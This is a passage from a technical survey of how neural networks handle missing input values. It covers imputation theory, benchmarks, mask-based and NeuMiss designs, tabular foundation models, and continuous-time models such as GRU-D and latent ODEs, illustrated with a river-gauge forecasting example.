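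Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2021), in *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?*, removed most of these restrictions. Their theorem covers every missingness mechanism, allows any of the inputs to be missing, and applies to almost all imputers that are deterministic and smooth, meaning that the filled value is a smooth function of the observed ones. If Φ(x_obs, m) is the completed case, there is a function g such that

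g(Φ(x_obs, m)) = E[Y | x_obs, M = m]

for all cases except a set with probability zero. A universally consistent learner will approach this g as its training set grows.

The proof is geometric, and the river's two inputs can illustrate it. Each hour is a point on a plane, with rainfall (x1) on one axis and the gauge reading (x2) on the other. Complete hours are scattered over the whole plane. If the program fills blanks with 0, hours missing only the gauge reading lie on the line x2 = 0, hours missing only rainfall lie on the line x1 = 0, and hours missing both lie at the origin. A line has no area, so a complete hour has zero probability of falling on either line, and the two lines cross only at the origin. A point's position therefore determines its mask, so the function g can return 2.2·x1 on the line x2 = 0, 2.6·x2 on the line x1 = 0, and x1 + 2·x2 everywhere else.

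The filled value thus works as a code for "missing", and its accuracy doesn't matter. The code must be the same in training and in use. If the program instead filled new blanks with the average of the new data, say 0.1, the points would lie off the line and g would treat them as complete hours.

The word "almost" excludes imputers that make two masks indistinguishable. Suppose the program fills a missing gauge reading with the rainfall value, and a missing rainfall value with the gauge reading. The two inputs are then equal in both cases, so the learner can't tell which one was missing. Giving the network the mask as an extra input solves this. The proof also assumes continuous inputs. For a categorical input such as blood group, Josse and colleagues recommend adding "missing" as its own category.

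The function g predicts the conditional target, which depends on the missingness mechanism, so the theorem does not cover missingness shift. The filled values may also be badly wrong as estimates of the gauge readings, so they are unsafe to reuse for other purposes, such as reporting past river levels.

### Why limited data weaken the theorem

Filling a missing gauge reading with 0 gives the function g a jump. At a rainfall of 1, the best forecast is 2.2 when the gauge is missing, but about 1 when the gauge is working and reads 0.001. An ordinary network computes a continuous function, so it can only approximate the jump with a very steep slope, and it needs many cases with gauge values near 0 to learn where to put that slope. Filling with 0.6·X1 removes the jump, because X1 + 2·X2 is then the right formula whether or not the gauge is working.

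This works only because the river rule is linear. When the rule is curved, filling in the correct conditional mean still leaves an error. Le Morvan and colleagues bounded this error using the rule's curvature and the remaining variance of the missing inputs. In the X² example, half the curvature times the variance is ½ × 2 × 1/12 = 1/12, which is the difference between 1/3 and 1/4. They also proved that when some cases are complete and this error is present, no continuous function of the filled data is optimal.

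The jumps may add little prediction error in practice. In the same 2021 paper, the researchers simulated 50 inputs with half the values missing and trained networks on 100,000 cases. Networks trained on data filled in with exact conditional means came close to the lowest possible risk in every setting, both MCAR and MNAR. However, a builder with real data can only estimate those means.

The number of masks is a more serious obstacle. In *Linear predictor on linearly-generated data with missing values*, Le Morvan, Prost and colleagues (2020) studied outcomes that are linear in the full inputs, with inputs that are normally distributed within each mask. The best predictor is then a separate linear formula for each mask, with 2^(d−1) × (d + 2) coefficients in total for d inputs. That is 8 coefficients for the river example, which has two inputs, 6,144 for ten inputs and about 11.5 million for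 twenty. If the builder fits each formula separately, using n cases in all, the excess risk is of the order of 2^d/n. A single linear formula on the zero-filled inputs and the mask has only 2d + 1 coefficients, so it requires far less data, but it usually cannot reach the lowest possible risk.

The river example shows how training and imputation interact. Suppose the gauge reading is missing in half of all hours, completely at random, and the rainfall reading is always available. The table gives the average squared error over all hours.

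| How the builder trains the forecaster | Gauge filled with 0 | Gauge filled with 0.6·X1 |
|---|---|---|
| On complete hours only | 3.00 | 2.28 |
| Linear model, on filled hours | 2.56 | 2.28 |
| Fully flexible model, on unlimited filled hours | 2.28 | 2.28 |

When missing gauge readings are filled with 0, training the linear model on the filled data raises the weight on rainfall from 1 to 1.73 and lowers the weight on the gauge from 2 to 1.56. The new weights are wrong both for hours with a gauge reading and for hours without one, but they work better overall than the original weights. The benefit of accurate imputation falls from 0.72 to 0.28 and then to zero as the model adapts better to the filled values.

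### How much better imputation helps on real data

Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024), in *Imputation for Prediction*, measured this benefit on 19 datasets, including house prices and bicycle rentals. They deleted 20% or 50% of the input values completely at random, then filled the gaps with the mean, chained linear regressions, missForest or the Gaussian conditional mean. They trained three predictors on the filled data: an ordinary feedforward network, an attention-based network called SAINT, and XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They ran each combination with and without the mask as extra inputs, on ten random splits of the data.

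They scored both steps with R-squared, the share of variance that an estimate explains, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean. For each dataset and predictor, they fitted a line of prediction score against imputation score. The slope was rarely above 0.1, so a gain of 0.1 in imputation usually brought a gain of 0.01 or less in prediction. For XGBoost, the average slope was about 0.025 or lower. With 50% of values missing, the best imputer scored about 0.3 higher than filling in the mean, which at that slope raises XGBoost's prediction score by only about 0.0075.

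The slope was highest for the feedforward network. Without the mask, better imputation had a statistically significant positive effect for this network but not for SAINT or XGBoost. The river figures follow the same pattern. Replacing 0 with 0.6·X1 raises the imputation R-squared by 0.36, and the corresponding slopes are 0.24 for the forecaster trained on complete hours, 0.09 for the retrained linear model, and zero for the fully flexible model.

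Adding the mask usually improved predictions, even though under MCAR the mask contains no information about the outcome. The advantage disappeared when Le Morvan and Varoquaux shuffled the mask's columns separately for each case, which kept the number of missing values but not their positions. They suggest that the mask helps the model represent the jumps by switching between the rule for recorded values and the rule for filled ones. This would also explain why a better imputer mattered less once the mask was present. On the bicycle data at 50% missing, for example, the feedforward network's slope was 0.23 without the mask and −0.01 with it.

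When the researchers repeated the experiment with MNAR gaps, making higher values more likely to be missing, better imputation helped even less. Without the mask, more accurate imputation made SAINT and XGBoost slightly worse on average, probably because these models can use the mean to distinguish filled values from recorded ones, while a realistic estimate looks like a recorded value.

These results support starting with a fast imputer and the mask, and switching to a better imputer only if it lowers the validation loss. The Gaussian conditional mean is a strong candidate, since it gave the most accurate filled values at 50% missing and ran about a hundred times faster than missForest. The experiment covered only numerical inputs and did not include multiple imputation, time series or newer large pre-trained models for tables. Its conclusions also apply only to predictors trained on filled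 data. The first row of the river table covers the case where a builder has to use a finished model trained on complete cases, which is where the imputer matters most.

### A benchmark for time-series imputation

Newer pre-trained models can fill gaps in series they were not trained on. Le Naour, Nabil and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Indexed Foundation Models the Future of Time Series Imputation?*, compared two of them with older methods on 33 datasets from fields such as climate, energy and traffic. They split the test data into four-week segments and hid either 50% or 70% of the readings at random, or two or four whole days. They scored each method by its mean absolute error after rescaling, so lower scores are better.

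| Imputer | Trained on each dataset? | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-TS | No | 0.293 |
| MoTM | No | 0.371 |
| SAITS | Yes | 0.386 |
| Linear interpolation | No training needed | 0.506 |
| CSDI | Yes | 0.664 |

TabPFN-TS describes each time by its position in the series and in daily and weekly cycles. It passes these descriptions and the recorded values to a network pre-trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic prediction problems. MoTM combines pre-trained curves with a simple regression fitted to the recorded points. Le Naour and colleagues developed MoTM themselves. Its lead over SAITS is doubtful because SAITS had a slightly better average rank across the tests, though the difference was not significant.

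BRITS also trailed, and the trained networks other than SAITS sometimes did worse than repeating the last value. However, the main comparison used one variable at a time, so methods that exploit relationships between variables could not benefit from them. Those relationships can matter more than the choice of imputer. In a separate test on French solar power with two days hidden, adding sunlight data cut the error of TabPFN-TS from 0.175 to 0.052. For electricity demand, adding temperature cut it only from 0.146 to 0.143. The benchmark measured the accuracy of the filled values and did not test whether they improved later forecasts.

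### Why accuracy on hidden values may not carry over to real gaps

Imputation benchmarks hide values that somebody recorded, because a score needs a true value for comparison. Yang and colleagues analysed the simplest version, in which the program hides one recorded value at a time, imputes it, and measures the error. They proved that the best expected score goes to an imputer that always fills in a single value, which for squared error is the mean of

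P(x_j | other observed values, x_j recorded),

whereas filling a real gap requires a value based on

P(x_j | other observed values, x_j missing).

The rest of the mask is the same in both expressions. The two distributions agree only if the probability that x_j is missing does not depend on x_j itself, given the other observed values and the rest of the mask. The hidden values cannot be used to test this condition, because all of them were recorded.

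The difference can be large. In hours when the rainfall is 1, the recorded readings from the gauge that fails whenever its reading would exceed 2 average 0.53. The best-scoring imputer therefore fills in 0.53, and its mean squared error on hidden values is also about 0.53. The readings lost in real failures in those hours average 2.32, and the same imputer's mean squared error on them is about 3.3, six times its test score.

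Scoring by squared error also favours imputers that understate how much the missing values vary. For the river with MCAR gaps, filling each gap with the conditional mean, 0.6·X1, gives an error variance of 0.64, while drawing at random from the correct conditional distribution gives 1.28. But the draws have a variance of 1, the same as real gauge readings, and the conditional means have a variance of only 0.36. A builder who needed draws for multiple imputation and chose a method by squared error would therefore reject the right one. Yang and colleagues propose criteria that compare whole distributions instead.

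The shape of the gaps also matters. *How to rank imputation methods?* argues that benchmark gaps made completely at random (MCAR) are unlikely to resemble real gaps, even when the real ones are MCAR. *From Reconstruction to Imputation* (2026) says it is standard practice to train and test neural imputers on the same type of gap, such as scattered points or blocks. It adds a test in which one variable is missing for the entire window. In the French wind-power data of Le Naour and colleagues, TabPFN-TS had an error of 0.098 when half the readings were hidden at random and 0.470 when whole days were hidden. Imputation for a river gauge that fails for days at a time should therefore be tested by hiding whole days of readings.

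A builder whose goal is prediction can test the imputers more directly. Nobody knows what the gauge would have read during a failure, but the level at the town in those hours is usually on record. The builder can restore the deleted hours to the validation data, fill the real gaps in them with each imputer in turn, and choose the imputer that gives the smallest forecast error.

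## Networks trained to accept missing inputs

Developers can also train a network directly on incomplete cases, without a separate imputer, so that it learns to handle missing values itself. With unlimited data, a network can make the best possible predictions whatever values are filled in, with few exceptions. The designs below therefore differ mainly in how much data they need and how they behave when a pattern of missing inputs is rare or new.

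### Industrial networks of the 1990s

Engineers who modelled chemical plants with back-propagation networks encountered missing data early. Keeler, Hartman and Ferguson, in *Method for operating a neural network with missing and/or incomplete data*, a patent first filed in November 1992, compare plant records to Swiss cheese. Electronic sensors supplied some readings, and staff entered gauge readings and laboratory results by hand, often at different intervals. Engineers usually discarded every incomplete case. If one input out of ten is missing half the time, this discards half the cases, even though most of the information in them was recorded.

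The patented system fills in each missing value and attaches an uncertainty to it. The more uncertain a training case's values are, the less the case influences the network's weights. For each prediction, a second model estimates the size of the network's error on similar inputs. A third, the validity model, counts the training cases close to the new input, because the network's output alone doesn't show whether there were any. A controller compares both results with thresholds and makes all, part or none of the recommended change to the plant. The design already treated noisy data and sparse data as separate reasons to distrust a prediction, though a patent is not evidence that a design works well.

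### Zeros plus the mask

The simplest current design replaces every missing value with 0 and gives the network the mask as extra inputs, so a model with d measurements receives 2d numbers. The mask helps some kinds of model more than others.

Suppose the river forecaster always has the rainfall, x1, and let m be the mask entry for the gauge. A linear model computes

ŷ = b + w1·x1 + w2·x2·(1 − m) + c·m.

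When the gauge is missing, this becomes (b + c) + w1·x1. The mask term shifts the forecast by c but leaves the slope on rainfall at w1, whereas the best forecast needs a slope of 1 when the gauge works and 2.2 when it doesn't. In the river example every average is 0, so the best c is also 0. With the gauge missing half the time, the linear model's average squared error is 2.56, the same as without the mask.

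Two hidden units are enough to change the slope. Many current networks replace the sigmoid with ReLU(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The forecaster starts from x1 + 2·x2·(1 − m) and adds

ReLU(1.2·x1 − C·(1 − m)) − ReLU(−1.2·x1 − C·(1 − m)),

where C is a constant larger than any value of 1.2·|x1|.

- With the gauge missing, m = 1 and the terms with C vanish. The difference is then 1.2·x1, whether x1 is positive or negative, and the forecast is 2.2·x1.
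- With the gauge working, m = 0 and both sums are negative. Both units return 0, and the forecast is x1 + 2·x2.

If C = 6 and rainfall is 1, the units return 1.2 and 0 without the gauge. With the gauge, the sums are −4.8 and −7.2, so both return 0. Because a normal variable is unbounded, no C always works, but C = 6 fails only when rainfall is more than five standard deviations from its mean, which happens about one hour in 200 years.

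Two similar units can raise the slope on the gauge from 2 to 2.6 when rainfall is missing. Two more can compute the linear part, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. Six hidden units can therefore give the best forecast for all four masks.

With more inputs, the corrections interact because the best substitute for one missing input depends on which others are present. Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2020) note in *NeuMiss networks* that the existing proof for this design required about 2^d hidden units for d inputs, although about d units had performed well in experiments on normally distributed data.

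Training can find such weights only if the mask varies in the training data. If the gauge is never missing during training, m is always 0, and the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight on m is also 0, because it is a multiple of m. Those weights keep their random starting values, and during the first outage they add an arbitrary amount to the forecast. The river builder who deleted every hour without a gauge reading would have this problem.

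### Hiding inputs during training

The best remedy is to restore the deleted hours. If they are lost, the program can create gaps by hiding recorded values. On each pass through the training data, it picks some inputs at random, sets them to 0 and their mask entries to 1, and leaves the outcome unchanged. Because the choice changes on every pass, one complete case can provide examples of many masks. Hiding values also tends to reduce overfitting, because the network can't rely too heavily on any one input.

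The hidden values are MCAR by construction, so a network trained this way on complete cases learns the unconditional target if those cases are representative. For the gauge that fails whenever its reading would exceed 2, they are not representative because the complete hours contain no high readings. At a rainfall of 1, the network therefore learns to forecast about 2.06 when the gauge is missing, while the true average in real outages is about 5.6.

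Mixing real and artificial gaps causes a milder form of the same error. Suppose the builder keeps the real outages and also hides 10% of the recorded readings. At a rainfall of 1, only about 29% of the gaps are then real, and the network forecasts about 3.1 when the gauge reading is missing. The artificial gaps dilute the information that real gaps provide. A second flag that marks the artificial gaps would let the network treat the two kinds differently.

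### One submodel per mask

A builder can avoid gaps inside the network altogether by training a separate model for each mask, using only the inputs that the mask leaves visible. Fletcher Mercaldo and Blume show why this can be optimal. The total risk is an average over masks,

R = Σ P(M = m) × (risk among cases with mask m),

and each submodel affects only its own term. Minimising every term therefore minimises the sum. The argument requires a loss computed case by case, so it doesn't cover the AUC, which compares cases with different masks.

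The main drawback is the amount of data needed. At the river's deployment rates, with rainfall missing in 2% of hours and the gauge independently missing in 50%, a year of 8,760 hours contains about 4,290 complete hours but only about 88 in which rainfall alone is missing. Those 88 hours are enough to fit a single slope but very few for training a neural network.

For rare masks, Fletcher Mercaldo and Blume suggest fitting the submodel to every case that has the required inputs, including cases where other inputs were also recorded. When missingness is informative, this changes what the submodel predicts. For example, a river submodel fitted to all hours instead of only to outages learns the unconditional target rather than the conditional one.

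A 2017 study re-analysed data from 9,105 seriously ill patients to predict a physiology score for the third day. Separate submodels generally outperformed mean imputation and multiple imputation. The size of the improvement depended on the missingness mechanism and on how strongly the missing inputs affected the outcome.

### NeuMiss layers and the series they imitate

Separate submodels learn nothing from one another, even when their masks differ by only one input. NeuMiss, the network that Le Morvan and colleagues proposed in 2020, shares its weights across all masks. Its design starts from the case where the inputs are jointly normal, the outcome is linear in them, and missingness is MCAR or depends only on observed inputs. The best forecast then uses the recorded values and replaces the missing ones with their Gaussian conditional mean. The expression for that mean contains (Σ_obs,obs)⁻¹,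 the inverse of the covariance matrix of the recorded inputs. Each mask needs a different inverse, and no simple formula converts one into another.

A *Neumann series* computes an inverse by repeated multiplication and addition. Starting from a first guess S, the program repeats

new S = I + (I − Σ_obs,obs) × old S,

where I is the identity matrix, the matrix counterpart of the number 1. For a single number such as 0.5, whose inverse is 2, a first guess of 1 leads to 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, then 1.75, then 1.875. The error halves at each step.

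The same matrix Σ serves every mask, because the program only has to ignore the rows and columns of the missing inputs. NeuMiss turns this into layers:

1. Subtract a learned mean from each recorded input and put 0 in place of each missing one.
2. Multiply the list by a table of learned weights, which plays the role of I − Σ.
3. Multiply each entry by 1 − m, which sets the entries of missing inputs back to 0.
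4. Add the starting list and repeat steps 2 and 3 in the next layer.
5. In a final layer, estimate the missing inputs from the result and combine them with the recorded ones to make the forecast.

The network multiplies by the mask instead of applying a sigmoid or ReLU. For 20 inputs, each layer has a table of 400 weights, whereas separate submodels could need over a million formulas.

Le Morvan and colleagues proved a bound on the error of the exact series. If the largest eigenvalue of Σ is below 1, each further step multiplies the bound by (1 − ν)², where ν is the smallest eigenvalue. Strongly correlated inputs make ν small, so the series converges slowly. For rainfall and gauge readings rescaled to a variance of 0.5, ν is 0.2 at a correlation of 0.6, and each step reduces the bound by 36%. At a correlation of 0.9, ν is 0.05 and each step reduces it by only about 10%. The network learns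 its weights instead of copying them from Σ, and in simulations it needed far fewer layers than the exact series for the same accuracy.

The 2020 simulations used normally distributed inputs and outcomes that were linear in those inputs, with half the input values missing. With MCAR gaps, estimating the full distribution by the EM algorithm worked best, but the researchers could not run it with 50 or more inputs. NeuMiss usually came second. With 10 inputs and 100,000 cases, its R-squared was less than 0.01 below the best possible. When the chance of a gap depended on the missing value itself, NeuMiss had the lowest error, followed by an ordinary ReLU network that received the mask and inputs with zeros in the gaps.

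In these simulations, adding layers improved NeuMiss but not the ordinary network. Le Morvan and colleagues proved that an ordinary layer with d ReLU units, given the mask and zeros in place of missing values, can reproduce a one-layer NeuMiss network up to constants that the next layer can absorb. This helps explain why the simpler design often works well. The evidence for deeper NeuMiss networks comes from a setting that suits them. To model curved relationships, NeuMiss would have to be part of a larger network.

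### Learned codes for missing values

A builder may also let training choose the number that replaces a blank. For an ordinary network that already receives the mask, this adds nothing. If r is the learned replacement and w is a weight in the first layer, the unit receives

w·(x·(1 − m) + r·m) = w·x·(1 − m) + (w·r)·m.

The last term is a weight on the mask, which the network could have learned without it. In *How to deal w___ missing input data*, Gauch, Kratzert and colleagues (2025) tried a learned replacement for missing values in river-flow models, saw no meaningful improvement, and used zero instead.

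Learned codes have a larger role in networks that first turn each input into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that later layers process. Such a network can learn a separate embedding that means "missing", or it can combine only the embeddings of the inputs that are present, which avoids the need for a placeholder value.

### River-flow models that lose weather data

Gauch and colleagues compared these approaches on 531 river basins in the United States. Their models predict daily streamflow from three weather products, each of which supplies five variables such as precipitation and temperature. The core is a recurrent network that reads the past 365 days, so a single missing day can block an unprepared model for a year. The researchers compared three ways to feed it:

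- *Input replacing* sets missing values to zero and adds one flag per product.
- *Masked mean* turns each product into an embedding of the same length and averages the embeddings of the available products.
- *Attention* also averages these embeddings, but calculates the weights from the features of the basin and the flags.

In the first experiment, each product was missing on any given day with a probability between 0 and 0.6, in both training and testing. The researchers scored the models with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is R-squared for a river's flow, and the Kling–Gupta efficiency, which combines correlation with errors in the average and variability of the flow. With no gaps, all three designs performed about as well as a standard model that cannot accept gaps. As more values went missing, the three designs' Nash–Sutcliffe scores fell by roughly equal amounts. The masked mean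 tended to have the best Kling–Gupta scores, and attention usually had the worst. Attention's weights stayed close to one third per product in most basins, so it had largely learned to reproduce the masked mean.

The second experiment removed one or two products for the entire period. It compared the general networks, trained with 10% of single days and 10% of whole sequences hidden, with specialist models, each trained for exactly the products that remained. With one product left, the specialists were usually significantly better, but their lead over the masked mean and attention was less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Input replacing tended to do worst. With two products left, the differences were too small to matter for most purposes.

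In a third experiment, one of the three products was available only in 51 basins of the Ohio, Cumberland and Tennessee rivers. All three designs, trained on all 531 basins, predicted flow in those 51 better than a model that never used that product, but none did better than a model trained on the 51 basins alone with all three products.

Gaps appear to do little harm in this setting because all three products describe the same weather with similar quality, so each is a good substitute for the others. The study therefore supports using one general network when inputs overlap, but provides little evidence about losing an input that has no substitute. Random single-day gaps are also easier to handle than the long outages that the second experiment imitated.

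Google's flood forecasting system uses the masked mean with four weather products. Gauch, Kratzert and colleagues (2026) note in a conference abstract that each added product generally improves accuracy but also makes an outage more likely. If each of four products is late 1% of the time, independently, at least one is late 3.9% of the time.

### A survival model with most of its inputs absent

A harder test comes from cancer genetics, where hospitals measure different sets of genes. Yavuz, Erdur and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT*, trained a network on 470 patients with a type of lung cancer, using 197 mutations as inputs. They applied it to 102 patients at an American centre that had tested for only 22 of those mutations. The other 175 inputs, or 88.8%, were missing for all of these patients.

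SHIFT gives each mutation its own embedding and excludes unmeasured mutations from attention, so only measured ones contribute to the prediction. For each patient during training, the program also draws a number between 0 and half the inputs and hides that many at random.

The researchers measured accuracy by the C-index, the share of comparable patient pairs that a model ranks in the right order of survival. Random ranking would score about 0.5. They trained five versions of each model on different parts of the data. The table gives the average score of the five versions and the score of their combined predictions for the American patients. The Cox model is the standard regression for survival, the random survival forest combines decision trees, and DeepSurv is a neural network.

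| Model | Treatment of missing inputs | Average of five | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHIFT, with hiding | Excluded from attention | 0.537 | 0.570 |
| SHIFT, without hiding | Excluded from attention | 0.510 | 0.555 |
| Cox model | Filled with means | 0.545 | 0.570 |
| Cox model | Filled from nearest neighbours | 0.494 | 0.496 |
| Random survival forest | Filled with means | 0.554 | 0.553 |
| DeepSurv | Filled with means | 0.558 | 0.551 |

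SHIFT matched a simple regression with mean imputation only when its five versions were combined, and its average result was worse than those of three mean-imputed models. Even its best result was close to chance. With 102 patients, luck alone could change a C-index by several hundredths, and Yavuz and colleagues did not test all the differences for significance.

Missing inputs explain only part of SHIFT's weak accuracy. It averaged 0.517 on held-out patients from the training cohort, who had all 197 inputs, and its combined score was 0.602 on another outside group with complete inputs. These mutations seem to predict survival poorly even when none are missing, so they are a poor test of how much accuracy a network keeps when inputs disappear.

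The maximum share of inputs to hide during training also needs to be chosen carefully. Yavuz and colleagues chose half because it gave the most consistent results across cohorts, in a comparison that included the outside cohorts used for testing. The validation scores for lung cancer narrowly favoured a maximum of a quarter, which gave a combined score of 0.559 for the American patients. A network trained with at most 98 of its 197 inputs hidden also has no training examples with 175 missing. Allowing all the inputs to be hidden would have covered that case, but it lowered the score to 0.536.

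Two other results favour the design, though neither is conclusive. In brain-tumour data with no missing inputs, hiding inputs during training raised the combined score from 0.548 to 0.583 in one outside cohort and from 0.501 to 0.567 in another. For lung cancer, adding the 102 incomplete American patients to the training data raised the score in the outside group with complete inputs from 0.602 to 0.629, so patients with few measurements may still be worth including in training.

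### Tabular foundation models

The designs so far need training on the builder's own data. A *tabular foundation model* comes already trained on a huge number of other tables. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, describe one called TabPFN, which works in three steps:

1. A program generates about 100 million artificial tables with different relationships between inputs and outcomes. It also varies the share and pattern of missing values.
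2. A network trains on these tables. For each one, it receives some rows with their outcomes and has to predict the hidden outcomes of the rest.
3. The user supplies a real table of labelled cases together with the new cases. The network returns predictions in one pass, without changing its weights.

The network has thus learned a general procedure for prediction, including ways to handle gaps. In effect, it averages over the explanations that are plausible for the user's table, given the artificial tables it was trained on. The January 2025 version targeted tables of up to 10,000 rows. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report by the model's developer, Prior Labs, describes a version that handles up to a million rows with up to 200 inputs. The new version joins a missing-value flag to each blank cell's value before computing the embedding, which applies the older method of zeros plus the mask within a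 much larger network.

Some evidence suggests that these models do better when missing values are not filled in first. *TIME* (2025), which combines TabPFN with image analysis, reports that models given incomplete medical tables generally scored higher than models given tables filled with medians. The comparison covers three datasets and only one simple imputer. A specialised design may add little when gaps are random. In *Nearly Optimal Bayesian Inference for Structural Missingness* (2026), a new model built for missing data performed about as well as TabPFN on most datasets with values missing completely at random (MCAR). *LimiX* (2025) describes a related model that can also fill the gaps in a new table without further training, though the gap-filling test hid only 5% of the cells.

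Larger claims depend heavily on the comparison. *Data Language Models* (2026) presents a foundation model called Schema-1, which its developers tested on 15 datasets by deleting values completely at random from the test rows only. They report that Schema-1 with 70% of values missing was more accurate than every competing system with 50% missing. XGBoost with mean imputation fell from an AUC of 0.924 on the original test data to 0.642 at 70%. But XGBoost was not trained with the added gaps, and it can accept missing values directly, without mean imputation. The fall mostly shows how a model performs when it has not been trained for such gaps, as in the first row of the earlier river table.

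It is also uncertain how well the artificial gaps resemble real ones. *Learning from Anonymized and Incomplete Tabular Data* (2026) warns that tabular foundation models typically assume conventional patterns of missing values and can perform worse when data quality is poor. They are also not always more accurate than established methods, as *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (2026) reports.

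The user's labelled rows serve the same purpose as an ordinary network's training data. If they contain outages like those expected in use, the model can learn how the outcome differs when the gauge is missing, but if every labelled row is complete, it has to rely on what it learned from artificial tables. The builder of the river model should therefore include the restored outage hours among the labelled rows and compare the forecasts on other real outages with those of a small network that receives the mask and zeros in place of missing values.

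## Networks for series measured at irregular times

Most of the networks described so far take a fixed list of inputs, so a series with uneven timing has to be placed on a regular grid first. Longer slots leave fewer blanks but discard more of the timing. Suppose a nurse records a patient's heart rate as 90 beats per minute at 8:00, 110 at 8:50, 120 at 9:00 and 116 at 13:00. A grid of ten-minute slots preserves these times, but 27 of its 31 slots are blank. A grid of one-hour slots has only three blanks, but the program has to average the readings from 8:00 and 8:50. The rise from 110 to 120 in ten minutes then looks like a rise from 100 to 120 in an hour.

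A recurrent network can read the four values in order without a grid. But an ordinary network's hidden state stays constant between readings, so its forecast would be the same if the readings had come ten minutes apart. A builder can add the time since the previous reading as an extra input, but this does not specify what the state should be between readings.

### GRU-D

Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values*, built GRU-D on the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a recurrent network with learned gates that control how much of the old state each step replaces. GRU-D fills a missing value with a mixture of the last reading and the variable's training mean:

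filled value = γ × last reading + (1 − γ) × mean, where γ = exp(−max(0, w·δ + b)).

Here δ is the time since the variable's last reading, and the network learns w and b separately for each variable. Suppose that at 11:00 the nurse records the patient's blood pressure but not the heart rate. If the mean heart rate is 80, w is 0.5 per hour and b is 0, then γ is e^(−1) ≈ 0.37, and the filled-in heart rate is 0.37 × 120 + 0.63 × 80 ≈ 95.

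GRU-D shrinks its hidden state in a similar way and also receives the mask. Che and colleagues justify the drift towards the mean by the body's tendency to restore its normal state. This can fail, as in the example, where the formula gives about 85 by 13:00 but the nurse measures 116. The filled value gets closer to normal as the gap lengthens, even if the patient's heart rate has stayed high.

When a variable does drift back to its mean, the formula works well. In the earlier river example, the correlation between gauge readings was multiplied by 0.95 for each hour between them. With w = 0.051 per hour, GRU-D's filled value is the best estimate available from the last reading. Its error variance is 1 − 0.95^(2h) after h hours, or 0.76 after fourteen hours. Carrying the last value forward and filling in the mean both give an error variance of about 1 after fourteen hours.

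### Differential-equation models

A differential equation gives the rate at which a quantity changes, and a solver adds up the changes over time. GRU-D's decay in the example is the solution of

dx/dt = −0.5 × (x − 80).

A simple solver with half-hour steps takes the heart rate from 120 to 110, 102.5, 96.9 and 92.7. Smaller steps bring the result closer to the exact value of 94.7.

*Latent ODEs for Irregularly-Sampled Time Series* (Rubanova, Chen and Duvenaud, 2019) applies this idea to the hidden state h of its *ODE-RNN*. It replaces the fixed rule with an ordinary differential equation (ODE), dh/dt = f(h), where f is a neural network. A solver integrates this equation from one reading to the next. At each reading, a recurrent step combines the integrated state with the new value, so the state jumps. Because f is learned, the state can rise, fall or oscillate between readings. But nothing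 corrects the state during a gap, so errors from f can build up in it until the next reading.

A *latent ODE* estimates one starting state and derives the whole series from it:

1. An ODE-RNN processes the readings backwards, here from 13:00 to 8:00, and returns a mean and a standard deviation for the state at 8:00.
2. The program draws a starting state from that normal distribution.
3. The solver integrates f forwards from 8:00 to any time of interest, including future times.
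4. A decoder turns the state at each time into a heart rate.

Readings affect the forecast only through the estimated starting state. If a doctor gives a drug at 10:00, the forecast path cannot change direction then unless the starting state at 8:00 encodes that event. *A Survey on Principles, Models and Methods* (2020) says that a single starting state may not preserve enough information about later parts of a series, and that the model does not directly accept times at which only some variables have readings. GRU-ODE-Bayes accepts such times and updates a continuously changing GRU state at each observation.

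Rubanova and colleagues also let the latent state predict when readings occur. The state sets a rate λ(t), and the log-likelihood of the reading times is

Σ log λ(t_i) − ∫ λ(t) dt.

The sum rewards a high rate at the times of readings, while the integral penalises a high rate at any time. The model can therefore use the measurement times as a clue to the patient's condition.

In a *neural controlled differential equation*, the program draws a curve X(t) through the readings, and the state h changes continuously with the curve according to dh = f(h) dX. A straight line from a heart rate of 120 at 9:00 to 116 at 13:00 gives 118 at 11:00. Adding time as a second curve lets the state change even when the heart rate is flat. A forecasting model running at 11:00 does not yet have the 13:00 reading, so it needs a curve based only on past values.

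Two later designs avoid step-by-step solvers. Neural Flows learn the solution curve directly. Continuous recurrent units (CRU) add random variation to the equation and use a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a prediction with a new measurement.

### Attention, sets, graphs and patches

Other designs do not follow a state through time and instead use the time of each reading as an input.

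- Set models such as SeFT treat every reading as a separate item that contains a time, a variable and a value, such as (9:00, heart rate, 120), and combine the items into one summary.
- Attention models such as mTAN turn each time into an embedding. They estimate the series at chosen reference times by averaging the readings, with weights that depend on the embeddings of the two times.
- Graph models such as GraFITi connect variables to times, with one link for each reading. A forecast fills in the value of a link to a future time.
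- Patch models such as tPatchGNN divide the timeline into segments, summarise the readings in each one, and pass the summaries to later layers.

*TRCF* (Zuo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a soft version of patches. Each slot has a centre c, and a reading at time t receives the weight exp(−(t − c)²/(2σ²)), where σ is a learned width. With σ = 1 hour, the heart-rate average is 109 for a slot centred at 9:00 and 115 for one centred at 11:00. The total weight of the readings is 2.59 at 9:00 but only 0.38 at 11:00, where the closest readings are two hours away. *TRCF* therefore gives the network a measure of this total weight along with each average, because otherwise an average of a few distant readings would look as reliable as an average of many close ones.

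Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Real-World Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*, handle long outages by removing any patch without readings, so the network has to use other patches and other variables. They train it for this by hiding random patches. Their model is designed for sensors with fixed sampling intervals, so it suits data from a river gauge that has failed better than measurements taken at a nurse's irregular visits.

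Each design makes some assumption about the time between readings, and long gaps show where it fails.

| Design | Assumption between readings | Problem in a long gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recurrent network | The state stays the same | Ten minutes and ten hours have the same effect |
| GRU-D | Each variable drifts towards its mean | A persistently high value is filled in as normal |
| ODE-RNN | The state follows a learned rule | Errors in the rule build up |
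| Latent ODE | The starting state determines the whole path | Outside events cannot redirect the path |
| Controlled differential equation | The variable follows the interpolated curve | The curve misses any peak between readings |
| Attention and patch models | Readings at related times are a good guide | The summary depends on a few distant readings |
| Set and graph models | The training data show how values depend on time | The network must extrapolate to gaps longer than those in training |

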